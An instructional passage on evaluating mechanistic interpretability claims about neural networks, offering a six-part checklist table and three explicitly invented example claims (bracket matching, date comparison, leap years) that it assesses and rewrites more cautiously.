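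A fluent step-by-step account is not evidence of how a network works, because its author could have written the same text about a network that works differently. This is true even when the author is a person, since anyone who knows the task can usually think of a sensible way to do it. A useful check is to run the whole analysis on a network with random or altered weights. If the explanation stays the same, it did not come from the network.

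Published explanations are also an imperfect standard for judging new ones. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't rely on published explanations. They swap the weights of two heads that supposedly perform the same function and check whether the model's output stays nearly the same. This tests whether the heads belong together, but not whether the description of their function is correct.

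### A table for assessing a claim

The six commitments can serve as a checklist. For each one, a reader or author notes what the claim states, what the experiments tested and what is missing:

| Commitment | Stated | Tested | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and behaviour | Which inputs, and what the model outputs? | On a sample from the whole range? | Which kinds of input did the sample leave out? |
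| Intermediate variables | Which quantities, with which values? | Does changing each one matter? | Does a step need a quantity that nobody has named? |
| Operations | Is there a rule for every step? | Does each step follow its rule when its inputs change? | Does a verb like "process" stand in for a rule? |
| Information flow | Which step uses which result? | By path patching or a similar method? | Which connections are only guesses? |
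| Steps yield the behaviour | Could a stranger write the program? | Does it match the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers? | What did the stranger have to make up? |
| Alignment map | Where and how does one read each variable? | By interchange interventions, with a random network for comparison? | Which variables have no location? |

Here are three invented claims, each with its evidence, a completed table and a more accurate wording.

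In Claim 1, researchers write, "We found the algorithm for closing brackets. Head 3.1 detects the open bracket, the MLP layer of block 4 processes it and head 6.0 outputs the match." They mean-ablated each component on 500 short pieces of Python code, and each time accuracy fell from 97% to below 60%.

| Commitment | Stated | Tested | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and behaviour | Closing brackets | 500 short pieces of Python | Other kinds of text, long code |
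| Intermediate variables | None | Nothing | Perhaps the type of the last open bracket |
| Operations | "Detects", "processes", "outputs" | Nothing | A rule for each step |
| Information flow | The order of the components | Nothing | Which component uses which output |
| Steps yield the behaviour | Too little to write a program | Nothing | The program |
| Alignment map | Three locations | Accuracy depends on each | What each location represents |

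*Rewritten:* "On 500 short pieces of Python code, the model's choice of closing bracket depends on heads 3.1 and 6.0 and the MLP layer of block 4. We do not know what they compute or whether they use each other's output."

**Claim 2** is "The model finds the earlier of two dates by converting both to day numbers and comparing them." The researchers wrote a program that does this without errors. It agreed with the model on 96% of 2,000 pairs of dates from the 2020s, which were the same pairs the model got right. A probe could read both day numbers after block 9.

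| Commitment | Stated | Tested | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and behaviour | Any two dates | Pairs from the 2020s | Other decades and date formats |
| Intermediate variables | Two day numbers | A probe can read them | Whether changing them changes the answer |
| Operations | Exact formulas, in code | Final answers only | Evidence that the model follows them |
| Information flow | The comparison uses both day numbers | Nothing | A test against comparing years, then months, then days |
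| Steps yield the behaviour | A working program | It matches every correct answer and no mistakes | An account of the mistakes |
| Alignment map | Activations after block 9 | The probe only | Interchange interventions |

The claim can be rewritten as follows: "For dates in the 2020s, comparing day numbers gives the model's answer 96% of the time but predicts none of its mistakes. The day numbers can be read after block 9. We have not tested whether the model uses them or compares years, months and days in turn."

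**Claim 3** is "The model applies the leap-year rule", which says that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. The model was right about every year from 1901 to 1999. Distributed alignment search found a direction after block 7 for "divisible by 4". On held-out pairs of years, swapping along this direction gave the predicted answer 94% of the time. The same method scored 51% on a network with random weights, where chance is 50%.

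| Commitment | Stated | Tested | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and behaviour | All years | 1901 to 1999 | Centuries, such as 1900 and 2000 |
| Intermediate variables | Divisible by 4, by 100 and by 400, each yes or no | The first | The other two, which are always "no" in this range |
| Operations | The full rule | The answer follows divisibility by 4 | How the model works out divisibility |
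| Information flow | From the digits to divisibility to the answer | The second link | The first link |
| Steps yield the behaviour | A rule that anyone can program | It matches on all 99 years | Any year where the exception matters |
| Alignment map | One direction after block 7 | Swaps on new pairs, with a random network for comparison | Locations for the other two variables |

The claim can be rewritten as: "For years from 1901 to 1999, one direction after block 7 represents whether the year is divisible by 4, and swapping it changes the model's answer as predicted 94% of the time. We do not know how the model computes divisibility, or whether it makes an exception for century years."

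The cheapest next experiment for the third claim would be to ask the model about 1900 and 2100.
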